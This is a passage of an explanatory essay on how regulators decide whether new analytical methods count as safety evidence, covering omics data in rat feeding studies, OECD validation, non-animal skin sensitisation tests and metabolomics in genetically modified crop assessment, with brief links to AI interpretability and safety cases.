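# How regulators decide whether new analytical methods count as safety evidence, and what follows for AI interpretability

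## What counts as safety evidence, and who decides?

In most countries, a company that wants to sell a new pesticide, food additive or medicine must first show a regulator that the product is safe enough. Safety evidence is the data or analysis that a decision-maker allows to count for or against that claim. Most of it comes from methods that regulators have known for decades, but when laboratories invent new methods, someone has to decide whether the results count. Omics methods, which measure very many molecules of one kind at once, are one of the harder recent cases. They cover genes (genomics), gene activity (transcriptomics), proteins (proteomics) and small molecules (metabolomics). AI developers now face a similar problem with interpretability, which means examining an AI model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour.

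### A feeding study with gene data attached

In an invented but realistic case, a company wants approval for a new food ingredient and sends a dossier to a committee of toxicologists. The main item is a 90-day feeding study in rats. It follows the standard method, *Repeated Dose 90-day Oral Toxicity Study in Rodents* (2025), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The laboratory gave three groups of rats a low, medium or high dose of the ingredient and kept a fourth group as a control. Each group had ten males and ten females, for a total of 80 rats. Technicians weighed the rats every week and measured their blood cells, liver enzymes and thyroid hormones. At the end, a pathologist examined several dozen tissues from the control and high-dose rats under a microscope.

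A study like this mainly looks for apical endpoints, meaning harms in the whole organism, such as organ damage or a tumour, rather than molecular changes. Toxicologists use these endpoints to work out the highest dose at which they saw no adverse effect. That dose can serve as the point of departure for calculating a safe exposure for people.

The company also submitted data that the recipe does not require, on the activity of 10,000 genes in frozen liver samples from the same rats. At the middle dose, the organs look normal, but the activity of several hundred genes has changed. This could be an early sign of damage that takes longer than 90 days to appear, in which case the safe dose should be lower. It could also be a healthy liver's response to an unfamiliar food. Or it could be partly chance. If the ingredient had no effect and the analyst tested each gene at the usual 5% threshold,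 about 500 genes would still appear to have changed. Analysts can correct for this, and the committee has to judge whether the company did so well.

Committees will probably see more of this. In June 2025 the OECD changed the 90-day guideline to let laboratories freeze spare plasma and tissue for "additional investigations such as omics". ICAPO (2025), a coalition of animal-protection groups that follows the OECD's work, counted seven animal-based guidelines with the same change, and added that it is not yet clear whether the change will reduce the number of animals used. The 90-day guideline contains no instructions for analysing the frozen tissue or interpreting the results.

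Whether gene data count as safety evidence depends largely on what the company wants to use them for. OECD's *Guidance on Good Practices and Standardisation of Sample Collection for Omics Analysis* (2025) lists the main regulatory uses: deriving a point of departure from molecular changes, justifying a group of similar chemicals so that data on one can fill gaps for another, and working out how a chemical causes harm. Regulators use the term "context of use" for the exact question a method is meant to answer and the decision it is meant to support. Gene data that help to explain a liver tumour at the top dose may be far too unreliable to set the safe dose.

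The type of analysis also matters. Targeted analysis measures a list of substances fixed in advance, while untargeted analysis records whatever the instrument detects. *Paving the way for a UK Roadmap* (UK FSA COT, 2021) summarises a workshop of the UK's Committee on Toxicity, where the metabolomics researcher Mark Viant saw advantages in fixed panels of molecules with known relevance to toxicity. He described one panel of about 2,000 genes and another of 722 metabolites. Untargeted analysis also detects signals that nobody can identify. The chemical company BASF keeps some of these in its analyses (under 10% of the total) because they help with prediction. Participants asked how a regulator should view an unidentified signal that rises with the dose, but the summary contains no answer.

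The term "new approach methodology" (NAM) covers non-animal tests, computer methods and methods that reduce animal use, when someone offers them as safety evidence. It includes omics. Carramusa, Mune and colleagues date the term to 2016 in *New Approach Methodologies (NAMs) to Support Regulatory Decisions for Chemical Safety*. They found that regulators often use NAMs to interpret animal results or to decide which chemicals to test first. NAMs have replaced animal tests for some local effects, such as skin allergy and eye irritation, but they do not expect this to happen soon for harms that involve several organs.

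### Four layers of acceptance

Regulators rarely have a single rule that admits or excludes a kind of evidence. Their decisions can be divided into four layers: what the law requires, what a test guideline standardises, what an expert committee finds persuasive, and what an official finally relies on. A method can get through one layer and stall at the next.

The law and the data requirements made under it determine what a company must submit, and these vary a good deal from place to place. ICCVAM's *Validation, Qualification, and Regulatory Acceptance of New Approach Methodologies* (2024), a report by a committee of 17 US federal agencies, notes that each agency works under its own statutes and that needs can differ even between centres of one agency. In the invented case, the law might require the 90-day study and not mention gene activity. The company may submit the gene-activity data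 anyway, but nobody has to give them any weight. Bettmann (2026), in *New Approach Methodologies in U.S. Chemical Regulation*, presents NAMs as a more efficient way to meet data requirements. He works for a science body linked to the animal-rights group PETA, so he is not a neutral source.

A test guideline specifies how to do a test, so that results from different laboratories mean roughly the same thing. The OECD maintains more than 160 of these guidelines but doesn't regulate anything itself. For omics, it has standardised only sampling and reporting. The OECD sampling guidance covers the steps from when an animal or cell leaves the experiment to when the frozen sample reaches the analyst. The OECD Omics Reporting Framework is a template for describing what the analyst then did. Two laboratories could follow both documents and still process the same liver samples in different ways.

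Expert committees judge what the results mean. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses panels of outside scientists, each covering a field such as genetically modified organisms or food additives. In the UK, the Food Standards Agency (FSA) draws on the Committee on Toxicity and, for foods without a history of use, the Advisory Committee on Novel Foods and Processes. According to UK FSA COT, regulators at the workshop tended to see a lot of uncertainty in omics data and wanted more case studies before trusting them. But a case study is convincing only if a regulator uses the data, and one remark in the discussion was that someone had to start doing so in "a proper decision-making context". Stuart Creton of Food Standards Australia New Zealand, a small agency with statutory deadlines, said his team made very limited use of NAMs, mostly for low-risk questions and screening. NAMs had,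 however, reduced the number of animal tests for a wine additive, potassium polyaspartate.

Finally, an official decides. EFSA only advises, and the European Commission and the member states decide. In Great Britain, the FSA makes recommendations on new foods and ministers authorise them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both reviews drug applications, using its own staff, and approves or refuses them. If a committee calls the gene data interesting but the official approves the ingredient based on the feeding study alone, the gene data did not affect the decision.

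In some industries, regulators rely much less on lists of required tests. They set a safety goal, and the operator responds with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, but object that safety cases for AI mostly address the moment of release, whereas the older practice follows a system from early design to retirement. A safety case leaves the choice of evidence largely to the developer. This suggests, though Feakins and colleagues do not make the point, that law and guidelines specify little about what counts as evidence, and that the decision depends mostly on whether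 a reviewer finds the argument persuasive.

### Why a guideline matters so much

A binding international agreement stands behind the OECD's test guidelines. Under the *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), data from a chemical test in one member country "shall be accepted in other Member countries" for purposes of assessment if the laboratory followed the OECD Test Guidelines and the OECD Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). GLP is a quality system for planning, performing, recording, archiving and reporting a study, and it does not address whether the test was the right one.

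The OECD's slogan for the arrangement is "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere". The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry more than 309 million euros a year. Countries outside the OECD can join, and the *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) lists seven that are full adherents: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

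"Accepted" here means only that the receiving country must include the study in its assessment. That country still decides how to interpret the results and which studies to require. For example, Japan could not reject a properly conducted 90-day study just because it was done in France, but a Japanese toxicologist could interpret the same liver findings differently and set a lower safe dose.

A company has to pay for a guideline study only once, because every adhering country must accept the data. If it uses a new method instead, it has to persuade each authority separately, and if one refuses, it may end up paying for the guideline study as well. So even a company toxicologist who thinks the new method is better has a good reason to order the guideline study. This seems to be a large part of why established methods persist, apart from any conservatism among committee members.

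The OECD does add new methods to its guidelines. It has amended them almost every year, and ICAPO (2026) reports a new guideline for ToxTracker, a laboratory assay for damage to genetic material. But the 1981 Decision covers data generated in accordance with a guideline, and the 90-day guideline prescribes no omics analysis. On a plain reading, other countries in the invented case would have to accept the feeding study but could ignore the gene data from the frozen livers.

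GLP is a separate obstacle. Kauffmann, Kamp and colleagues (2017) worked through its requirements in *Framework for the quality assurance of 'omics technologies considering GLP requirements*, after an industry-sponsored workshop in Madrid. Under GLP, a laboratory must write its study plan beforehand, but early results in a genome-wide analysis can require unplanned processing, and each such step needs a written and justified amendment. The laboratory must also define its raw data, which differ between instruments, validate its software, and show that anyone can reproduce the final result from those raw data. Kauffmann and colleagues thought many of the requirements feasible, but they judged full compliance with some "virtually impossible" and settled for procedures as close to GLP as the technology permits. The OECD has since published a reporting template and sampling guidance that fill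 part of that gap.

### Validated, qualified, accepted

People often use these three words as if they meant the same thing.

Validation establishes that a method is accurate, reliable and relevant for a stated purpose. Tests for skin sensitisation, in which contact with a chemical makes someone allergic to it, are the usual example of successful validation. OECD Guideline 497 combines several non-animal tests, matched to steps in the biological process that leads to the allergy.

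Qualification is a regulator's ruling that any applicant may rely on a tool for a stated use. In 2008 the FDA qualified a set of proteins in urine as signs of kidney injury in rat studies, so a drug company that uses them for that purpose does not have to make the scientific case for them again.

Regulatory acceptance means that a regulator uses a method's results in a decision. As an example, ICCVAM cites a human health risk assessment in which the US Environmental Protection Agency used a point of departure for inhalation toxicity derived from a computer model and a test on human cells.

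A method can have one of these without the others. ICCVAM warns that an agency may refuse a method that others consider valid, because the agency works under a different regulation. It also accepts that, for some uses, a method can give an agency valuable data without completing every step of formal validation. ICCVAM has retired its 1997 criteria, and it holds that confidence in a method builds gradually and always for a particular use.

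That flexibility is sensible, but it makes the outcome less predictable for applicants, who can no longer rely on a completed procedure to settle the matter. It also hasn't made regulators confident yet. Carramusa and colleagues interviewed at least 20 experts from around the world, and they list regulators' lack of confidence in how well NAMs predict harm, compared with animal studies, among the biggest barriers. They add that regulatory bodies have been slow to accept alternatives to the usual validation process.

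### How a committee differs from a court

American judges face a similar problem when an expert witness relies on an unfamiliar technique. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court in Washington, D.C., excluded a lie-detection test based on blood pressure because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court dropped that rule for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), though some states still apply it. The families in *Daubert* blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. Their experts drew on animal studies, cell studies, chemical structure and a reanalysis of human data, which is much the same mix of evidence that toxicology committees review. The Court told judges to consider whether scientists can test the technique and have done so, whether it has gone through peer review, what its error rate is, whether standards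 control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. The Court meant these factors as a guide, with no single one decisive.

A toxicologist would recognise every item on the list, but a committee uses the answers differently. The judge decides whether a jury, usually of laypeople, may hear the evidence. Committee members are specialists who can read everything, give a weak result a little weight and ask the company for another experiment. They also estimate the future risk to people who have not yet eaten the ingredient, whereas the court decides who caused a past injury. So gene data without a known error rate might never reach a jury but could still lead a committee to ask for a longer feeding study.

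The error rate is also harder to determine than the *Daubert* list suggests, because someone has to decide what counts as an error. The comparator, the accepted method against which a new one is judged, is usually a test in rats or rabbits, and ICCVAM insists that a NAM may give better information about people than the animal test does. If so, some of the disagreements between the two are errors in the animal test.

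## What must a new method show to be validated?

Toxicologists use OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), or GD 34, much as judges use the *Daubert* factors. Its principles go back to a 1996 workshop in Solna, Sweden, and the drafting lasted from 1998 to 2005. To count as validated, a test must be both reliable and relevant. It is reliable if it gives the same results when the same laboratory or another one repeats it, and relevant if it correctly measures or predicts the harm that the regulator cares about. A test can be reliable without being relevant. For example, a laboratory could measure a chemical's colour precisely and get the same answer every time without learning whether the chemical causes cancer.

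### The classical criteria

The developer begins with a protocol detailed enough for a stranger to follow. It must specify the cells or animals to use, what to measure, how to analyse the data and which results count as positive. If analysts can choose the rule for a positive result after seeing the data, they can make almost any test look good on chemicals whose effects they already know. The OECD lets them adjust the rule during a validation study if they document the change and justify it scientifically.

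The developer's laboratory then repeats the test to measure how much the results vary between runs. GD 34 sets no general limit on this variation. The people managing the study should decide before it starts how much they will accept.

Next, at least one outside laboratory tries the protocol. The OECD recommends this trial phase because tests that work well for their inventors, or on a narrow range of chemicals, sometimes do worse in other laboratories or on other chemicals. In the full study, three or four laboratories are often enough to measure reproducibility. Adding more raises the cost, and the number of animals if the test uses them, without necessarily improving the science.

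The laboratories test reference substances, which are chemicals whose effects toxicologists already know. The set should include chemicals that cause the harm strongly, moderately and weakly, as well as harmless ones, and it should resemble what regulators will later assess. The chemicals are normally coded so that technicians cannot bias their readings towards the expected answer. Because some of the chemicals are dangerous, a laboratory may also receive safety information in sealed envelopes, to be opened only in an emergency. At the end, it returns every envelope and explains in writing why it opened any of them.

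The developer also has to state the limits of the test, such as which kinds of chemicals it works for. Cells in a dish may lack the enzymes that turn a harmless chemical into a harmful one in the body. Some tests can identify active substances but not inactive ones, so a negative result from them means very little. Scientists with no stake in the outcome then review the whole study, and they should have access to all the data.

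How much of this a developer must do depends on how the method will be used. In the invented feeding study, the company added measurements of gene activity to a standard 90-day test in rats. For new measurements attached to a complicated existing study, OECD asks for "some degree of validation", to show that the additions are feasible, do not disturb the existing measurements and are not redundant. Frozen liver samples could probably meet the first two conditions easily, since technicians take them after the rats are dead. But the company would need to show far more if it wanted to use the gene data to set the safe dose, because the changes in gene activity would then have to predict damage.

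Regulators may accept results from a method that has not been formally validated, such as a mechanistic study that helps explain another result. But the OECD generally discourages them from accepting unvalidated tests, and it asks for a written justification when someone considers validation unnecessary. Regulators accepted many older tests without formal validation by present-day criteria, and the OECD's test guidelines are largely based on such tests.

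### Sensitivity, specificity and small samples

A test's performance on reference substances usually comes down to two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of harmful substances for which the test is positive. Specificity is the share of harmless substances for which it is negative. In an invented example, a developer runs a test on 40 harmful and 20 harmless chemicals:

| | Harmful chemicals | Harmless chemicals |
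| --- | --- | --- |
| Test positive | 36 | 5 |
| Test negative | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 20 |

The sensitivity is 36 out of 40, or 90%, and the specificity is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Toxicologists often report the average of the two, called balanced accuracy, which here is 82.5%. They prefer it to the overall share of correct answers because reference sets tend to contain many more harmful chemicals than harmless ones. In a set of 135 harmful and 33 harmless chemicals, a test that was always positive would be right for 80% of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

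A regulator can't judge from these two numbers alone how far to trust a single result, because that also depends on how common the harm is. Suppose companies use the test from the table on 1,000 new chemicals, of which 100 are harmful. It will be positive for 90 of the harmful ones and 225 of the 900 harmless ones, so only 29% of the positive results will be right. Of the 685 chemicals with a negative result, 10 will be harmful. A company could reasonably use this test to decide which chemicals to study further, but a regulator who banned every chemical with a positive result would mostly be banning harmless ones.

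All of these figures also depend on how many substances the developer tested. Suppose a set contains five harmless substances and the test is negative for all five. The observed specificity is 100%. But if the true specificity is *p*, the chance of five correct results in a row is *p*⁵, which is about 5% for *p* = 0.55. So a test that is wrong about nearly half of all harmless substances would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. In statistical terms, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the specificity is about 55%. To raise the bound above 80%, the developer would need 14 correct results out of 14, and would need 29 out of 29 for 90% and 59 out of 59 for 95%.

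Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the five substances as a random sample of those regulators will see. Developers choose reference substances partly because the existing data on them are clear, so difficult borderline cases are probably under-represented.

Harmless substances are also harder to find than harmful ones, which the US committee ICCVAM attributes to a historical bias in the literature towards positive results. The shortage is worse for effects in people. OECD points out that human data are lacking on chemicals that do not cause the effect being tested for, and that without such data nobody can calculate a test's false positive rate.

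### From a fixed procedure to fitness for purpose

ICCVAM accepts the principles in GD 34 but criticizes the process. Though flexible in theory, it has proved slow and expensive, and it suits cases where one new test replaces one animal test. Developers now often combine several cell tests, chemical tests and computer models, none of which could replace the animal test alone. The committee therefore lets the intended use determine how much work each criterion requires. For example, it doubts that comparisons between laboratories are always necessary or feasible for large robot-run screening systems or machine-learning models.

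In exchange, ICCVAM puts more weight on understanding why a method works. Under GD 34, the link between a test result and the harm may be only a correlation, although the OECD prefers a biological connection. ICCVAM also accepts correlations but warns that they make confidence harder to build and may limit the method to chemicals like those in the validation set. This seems right, because if nobody knows why a test succeeded on 60 chemicals, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on a 61st of a different type.

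The OECD has been moving the same way. In a document on its guideline programme, it accepts that innovative methods "may require new ways to conduct the validation". *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a session outline from ESTIV, the European society for non-animal toxicology, describes a revision that will include clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation.

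The FDA drug centre's draft for industry, *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), builds on ICCVAM's report and divides validation into four features.

The company first states the context of use, such as helping to choose the first dose for people, or finding out why a drug harmed animals and whether the same could happen in patients.

To show human biological relevance, a company explains how its method connects to the human body. For a liver toxicity test, the FDA expects the relevant types of liver cell and evidence that they function as they would in a liver, for example by making the blood protein albumin. The company should also explain how the mechanism in the test relates to outcomes in clinical trials.

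Technical characterisation covers most of what GD 34 calls reliability. The company describes the doses, the source of the cells, the statistics and the reference compounds, and reports sensitivity and specificity for the stated use. It also shows that results are stable over time and across batches of cells. For organ chips, which are small devices that house living cells, the company should show that the device doesn't absorb the drug, because absorption would lower the dose the cells receive below what the company thinks it is.

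The last feature, fit-for-purpose, is nearly circular, because a method is fit for purpose if it helps the drug centre make a regulatory decision. The recommendations listed under it are more useful. If an established method exists, the company should provide data showing that the new one characterises the risk at least as well. The company should also discuss the new method's limitations and explain what the findings add to the overall assessment of the drug's risks. The new method can replace a traditional one, fill a gap where no good model exists, or confirm what other tests found.

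In the draft, the FDA says that a method "does not necessarily need to be validated" for the agency to consider it. It adds that an unvalidated method may adequately address a specific concern about a drug, and that reviewers always consider it together with everything else they know about the product. Two pages later, the FDA calls validation "critical" to establishing that the data are reliable. The two statements are compatible if the agency no longer requires validation before considering a method, but validation still affects how much weight reviewers give the result. A company that skips validation saves time at the start but risks reviewers not believing the data.

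The FDA announced the draft on 19 March 2026 and asked for comments by 18 May. The FDA web page labels the draft "not for implementation". A final version could change the wording, but it would contain recommendations and would not bind companies or the agency.

### How skin sensitisation tests succeeded

Non-animal methods have succeeded for skin sensitisation partly because scientists know the steps by which a chemical makes someone allergic, a chain that toxicologists call an adverse outcome pathway. The chemical enters the skin and binds to proteins, altering them. Keratinocytes, the main cells of the outer skin, respond by switching on protective genes. Dendritic cells, a type of immune cell, also become active and carry the altered protein to the nearest lymph node, where T cells that recognise it multiply. The person is now sensitised, and the next contact with the chemical can cause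 a rash.

The usual animal test, the local lymph node assay, measures the multiplication step in mice. Technicians apply the chemical to each mouse's ears and use a radioactive marker to measure how fast cells multiply in the lymph nodes that drain the ears. If the cells multiply at least three times as fast as in untreated control mice, the chemical counts as a sensitiser.

Three non-animal tests cover the earlier steps. Casati, Asturiol and colleagues (2022), in *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation*, give the exact rules:

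- The direct peptide reactivity assay (DPRA) measures binding to proteins, without any cells. A technician mixes the chemical with two short synthetic protein fragments, and the result is positive if on average more than 6.38% of the fragments disappear.
- KeratinoSens measures the keratinocyte response. When the protective genes switch on, the cells make luciferase, an enzyme that produces light. The result is positive if luciferase rises more than 1.5-fold while over 70% of the cells remain viable.
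- The human cell line activation test (h-CLAT) measures the dendritic cell step through two surface markers. It is positive if the marker CD86 rises more than 1.5-fold or CD54 more than 2-fold, with over half of the cells viable.

None of the three tests is good enough to replace the mouse test on its own. OECD Guideline 497, adopted in 2021 after three years of expert evaluation, therefore contains fixed rules for combining them, called defined approaches. The simplest is "2 out of 3". If a chemical is positive in the DPRA and negative in KeratinoSens, the laboratory also runs the h-CLAT and uses the majority result. No expert weighs the results, so two laboratories with the same data must reach the same conclusion.

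The guideline's other original rule is a points system that combines the DPRA, the h-CLAT and a computer prediction based on the chemical's structure. Its two versions use different software for the prediction. A total of 0 or 1 means the chemical is not a sensitiser, 2 to 5 means it is a moderate or weak one, and 6 or 7 means it is a strong one.

Results near a cut-off are less reliable. A chemical that depletes 6.5% of the fragments is barely positive, and another run could easily be negative. The expert group used the validation data to calculate a borderline range around each cut-off. A 2-out-of-3 conclusion counts as high-confidence only if two tests agree and both results lie outside that range. Otherwise the assessor has to look for other evidence.

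To measure how well the rules work, the group collected mouse results and threw out studies that did not meet its criteria. It normally accepted a negative result only if the mice had received the chemical at a concentration of at least 50%. This left 168 chemicals with a clear classification, of which 135 were sensitisers and 33 were non-sensitisers. Casati and colleagues report that, against the mouse data, the three approaches (2 out of 3 and the two versions of the points system) had sensitivities of 82–93%, specificities of 67–85% and balanced accuracies of 80–84%. The points systems put 71% of chemicals in the right potency class and never classed a strong sensitiser as harmless or a harmless chemical as a strong sensitiser.

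The group also checked whether the methods could detect chemicals that become sensitisers only after air or the body's enzymes alter them, a well-known weakness of test-tube methods. The set contained 29 such chemicals. The points systems detected essentially all of them, while the "2 out of 3" method had a sensitivity of 83% and more inconclusive results. All 29 were positive in mice, so the comparison can't measure false alarms.

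Casati and colleagues calculated the performance figures only from high-confidence predictions, so performance is likely to be worse for borderline chemicals. The underlying data may also make the tests look better than they are. Lhasa Limited's *Generation of novel in chemico in vitro skin sensitisation data* (2023) compared newly generated results with a larger set that the cosmetics industry had published earlier, and found the new results generally less predictive of both mouse and human data. Lhasa sells software for this purpose, including the program behind one of the points systems, but that gives it no obvious reason to make the laboratory tests look worse. The guideline as adopted also did not cover mixtures, although many products that touch the skin are mixtures.

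Regulators have nonetheless kept extending it. In 2025 they allowed substitutes for some of the original tests, and the rules for combining results stay the same when a laboratory uses one (OECD, 2026). OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) lists two further additions, made in 2025 and 2026, that produce a point of departure instead of a yes-or-no result. One is SARA-ICE, which estimates the dose with a 1% chance of sensitising someone in a human population. Unilever, which helped develop SARA-ICE, reports in *SARA-ICE defined approach added to OECD skin sensitization guideline* (2025) that it draws on data for over 400 chemicals.

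The FDA uses skin sensitisation as its example of success too. Its drug centre has accepted tests on reconstructed human skin in place of the mouse test, and it credits this success to the well-defined pathway, the work on predicting effects in people and validated guidelines.

### When the animal test is wrong

A balanced accuracy of 80–84% against the mouse test may understate how well a new method predicts allergy in people, because the mouse test is itself sometimes wrong. Suppose that 50 of 100 chemicals cause allergy in people, and that the mouse test correctly classifies 40 of those 50 and 40 of the other 50. It is then positive for 50 chemicals (40 true sensitisers and 10 false alarms). A new test that classified all 100 chemicals correctly would agree with the mouse test on only 40 of those 50 positives, so its measured sensitivity would be 80%. Its measured specificity would also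 be 80%, by the same arithmetic, while a test that gave the same results as the mouse test, errors included, would score 100%.

The solution is to compare both tests with results in people, which is possible for skin sensitisation because researchers have done patch tests on human volunteers. The expert group found usable human data for 66 chemicals. Using these data, Casati and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 58% for the mouse test and 69–88% for the defined approaches. For potency, the figures were 64% for the mouse test and 72–73% for the points systems. They conclude that each approach performs at least as well as the mouse test. Most of them work for organisations that helped produce the guideline, so they had an interest in its success, but the figures support their conclusion.

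The evidence on specificity is limited because only 11 of the 66 chemicals were non-sensitisers. The specificities against human data ranged from 44% to 88%, and with at most 11 harmless chemicals, those percentages can only be 4 out of 9 and 7 out of 8. The one-sided 95% lower bound for 7 out of 8 is about 53%, and the corresponding upper bound for 4 out of 9 is about 75%. These ranges overlap so much that the data hardly show which of the defined approaches is better at clearing harmless chemicals. The mouse test's poor score depends on the same few chemicals. The sensitivities, at 89–94%, have a firmer basis because the human set contains 55 sensitisers. Many of the human results come from reports on fragrance ingredients, and it is unclear how far they apply to pesticides or industrial chemicals.

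Repeating an animal test can also give different results. ICCVAM cites seven publications on the reproducibility of animal tests for a range of harms, and reports only that reproducibility varies. The causes could include natural variation between animals, differences in protocol, impure samples and reporting errors. For the mouse test, OECD reports that the expert group could assign an unambiguous class to about 86% of the chemicals it considered; the available mouse studies were inconclusive for the rest. When the group also marked borderline cases, 31 of 194 chemicals (16%) fell between weak sensitiser and non-sensitiser.

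Variation in animal test results limits how well any new method can score. Suppose two runs of an animal test on the same chemical agree 85% of the time. If the errors are random, each run gives the chemical's typical result about 92% of the time. Even a method that always predicted the typical result would match a single animal study in only 92% of cases. ICCVAM therefore wants assessors to judge the variation in a new method relative to the variation in the animal data.

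Repeating an animal test also cannot correct for differences between species. ICCVAM mentions that the rabbit's eye, long used in irritation tests, differs from the human eye in anatomy and physiology, and that some of the molecules that drugs act on do not exist in other animals. If a drug's target is missing in animals, the committee thinks a comparison with animal results may not be necessary. For differences like those in the eye, it wants assessors to consider how relevant both the new method and the animal test are to people.

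A developer could blame every disagreement between a new method and an animal test on the animal. ICCVAM therefore asks developers to explain conflicting results wherever possible, based on the biology of the species the regulator wants to protect. It also points out that many laws do not allow a new method to be less protective than the old one, and that an animal may reveal a complex effect that the new method does not cover. Developers can test their explanation against human data if they have them, but ICCVAM notes that such data are rare for most harms and chemicals. Researchers could put fragrance ingredients on volunteers' skin, but nobody can ethically run the equivalent experiment for liver damage or birth defects, so new methods for those harms are usually compared with animal tests.

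## Why is omics profiling not required for genetically modified crops?

When regulators assess a genetically modified (GM) crop, they usually compare it with an ordinary crop. If a company inserts a gene into a soybean so that it survives a weedkiller, regulators ask how the new soybean differs from the soybeans that people already eat. The company answers by measuring a few dozen substances from a fixed list. Omics instruments can measure hundreds or thousands, and some scientists have long wanted regulators to use them, but EU law does not require companies to provide omics measurements.

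### The fixed list

In 1992, before any genetically modified crops were on sale, FDA scientists suggested that genetic engineering might accidentally switch on dormant metabolic pathways, according to *Evaluation of the use of untargeted metabolomics in the safety assessment* (Bedair and Glenn, 2020). A plant might then produce a toxin that its parent did not.

Regulators responded with the comparative assessment. EFSA's *Guidance for risk assessment of food and feed from genetically modified plants* assumes that traditionally cultivated crops have a history of safe use. The company therefore grows its GM crop alongside a conventional counterpart, ideally a "near-isogenic" line, which has almost the same genes but lacks the inserted one. It also grows several other conventional varieties to show how much the crop normally varies. The laboratory then measures the substances listed in the OECD's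 "consensus document" for that crop, mainly nutrients and antinutrients (substances that interfere with nutrition). If the two crops match, apart from any change the company intended, regulators call them substantially equivalent.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 503/2013* (European Commission, 2013) sets out what a company must submit in the EU. Besides composition, EFSA's experts look at the inserted DNA, the toxicity and allergenicity of any new protein, and the effects on the environment. The EU also requires a trial in which animals are fed the whole food.

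The comparison has two steps, which EFSA describes on its page for a 2018 meeting on omics. The test of difference compares each substance in the GM crop with the same substance in its counterpart. The test of equivalence then checks whether the GM crop's value lies within the natural variation among the conventional varieties. If the GM crop has 10% more of some vitamin than its counterpart but ordinary varieties differ by 40%, the assessors will not normally worry about it. If the value is outside the natural range, experts must judge whether it matters for safety.

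The choice of range mattered in Monsanto's 2009 application for Intacta, a soybean that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate and kills certain caterpillars. The company measured 53 components and found significant differences from the counterpart in 11 of them. Chance alone would produce about three at the usual 5% threshold. Monsanto had grown 20 conventional varieties in its own trials, but it widened the range with published values and a crop-composition database, and all 11 components fell within it. EFSA concluded in 2012 that Intacta was as safe as its counterpart. Critics object that anyone can make a crop pass by widening the range. In the extreme case, a GM soybean could count as "equivalent" to maize if the reference set included maize.

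Their main objection, however, is that testing for a fixed list of components cannot reveal an unexpected toxin. Bedair and Glenn point out that the OECD's components make up more than 95% of a crop's dry matter. In a kilogram of dry soybeans, the rest could still weigh up to 50 grams, and some poisons are dangerous in milligrams. The feeding trial might catch a strong toxin, but it is less likely to catch a weak one, or one that takes years to do harm.

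Critics also complain that EFSA treats the list inconsistently. They object that EFSA accepts the list as sufficient to show equivalence when the company finds no differences, but not as sufficient to show non-equivalence when it finds some. I think this complaint is weaker than it looks, because a difference in vitamin content may be real and harmless. EFSA presents the comparison as a starting point for the assessment, so it makes sense for a difference to lead to more questions. But a change in an unlisted substance won't lead to those questions, because the comparison doesn't cover it.

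### How much do ordinary crops vary?

Any wider test needs a baseline for normal variation. Clarke, Alexander and colleagues (2013) produced one for soybeans in *Assessment of Genetically Modified Soybean in Relation to Natural Variation*. They used three instrument methods to measure 169 metabolites in eight seeds from each of 49 conventional lines. The average in the highest line was only 1.4 times the average in the lowest for stachyose, a sugar, but over 200 times for allantoin, which the plant uses to store nitrogen. For more than half of the metabolites, the difference was less than tenfold.

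They then tested a GM soybean that tolerates the weedkiller mesotrione. Its developers had inserted a modified oat gene into a conventional variety called Jack. Two forms of tocopherol (the vitamin E family) had the lowest p-values, and both are products of the pathway that the inserted gene affects. Only one remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A few other substances had fairly low p-values, which could be due to chance. Clarke and colleagues concluded that, apart from the engineered pathway, they could not readily tell the GM line from conventional soybeans.

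That is good evidence that this modification did not disturb the seed's metabolism much, but weaker evidence that profiling would catch a toxin. The laboratory identified the 169 metabolites by matching them to a library of known chemicals, so an unknown toxin would not be among them. One test also reduced all the measurements to a single score, which captured only about 27% of the variation between lines. For a substance like allantoin, the natural range is so wide that almost any GM soybean would fall inside it. Clarke and colleagues themselves wrote that an absence of disturbances would not guarantee safety.

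Much of the other evidence comes from maize. Bedair and Glenn summarise several studies of 50 conventional hybrids from the seed company DuPont Pioneer. In one, Asiago and colleagues analysed 654 grain samples and 695 samples of forage (the leafy part that cattle eat) from six North American locations. The growing environment affected up to 50% of the metabolites, and genetic background affected less than 2%. Tang and colleagues later grew hybrids at eight locations and found that the environment affected between 12% and 90% of the metabolites in grain, while genetics affected 27%. The environment mattered more in these studies, but the estimates for genetics differ widely, so the results evidently depend a lot on the method and the sites.

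None of these 50 hybrids was genetically modified, but Frank and colleagues compared GM and ordinary maize, over three years at two sites in South Africa and at two sites in Germany, and traced most differences to location and season. Harrigan and colleagues compared closely related maize lines with and without an inserted gene at three US sites. They attributed the remaining differences to conventional backcrossing, in which breeders repeatedly cross a plant with an established variety, leaving some stretches of the original DNA in place.

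These results make it hard to argue that genetic modification disrupts plants more than weather or ordinary breeding does. But they describe averages, and regulators want to know whether a particular plant contains something harmful. The share of metabolites that respond to rain or soil doesn't help much with that. A GM plant that made one new toxin but was otherwise normal would differ from its parent in one metabolite out of several hundred, so the two would look very similar in any of these studies.

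### Six proteins outside the range

Critics have also applied EFSA's two tests to omics data from Intacta. In November 2017 they sowed Intacta in southern Brazil, together with its non-GM counterpart and five commercial varieties. They collected leaves from seven plots before the plants flowered and measured 74 metabolites and several thousand proteins. For each protein that differed between Intacta and its counterpart, they used the conventional varieties to calculate a 99% tolerance interval, a range that should contain, with 95% confidence, 99% of the values found in commercial soybeans.

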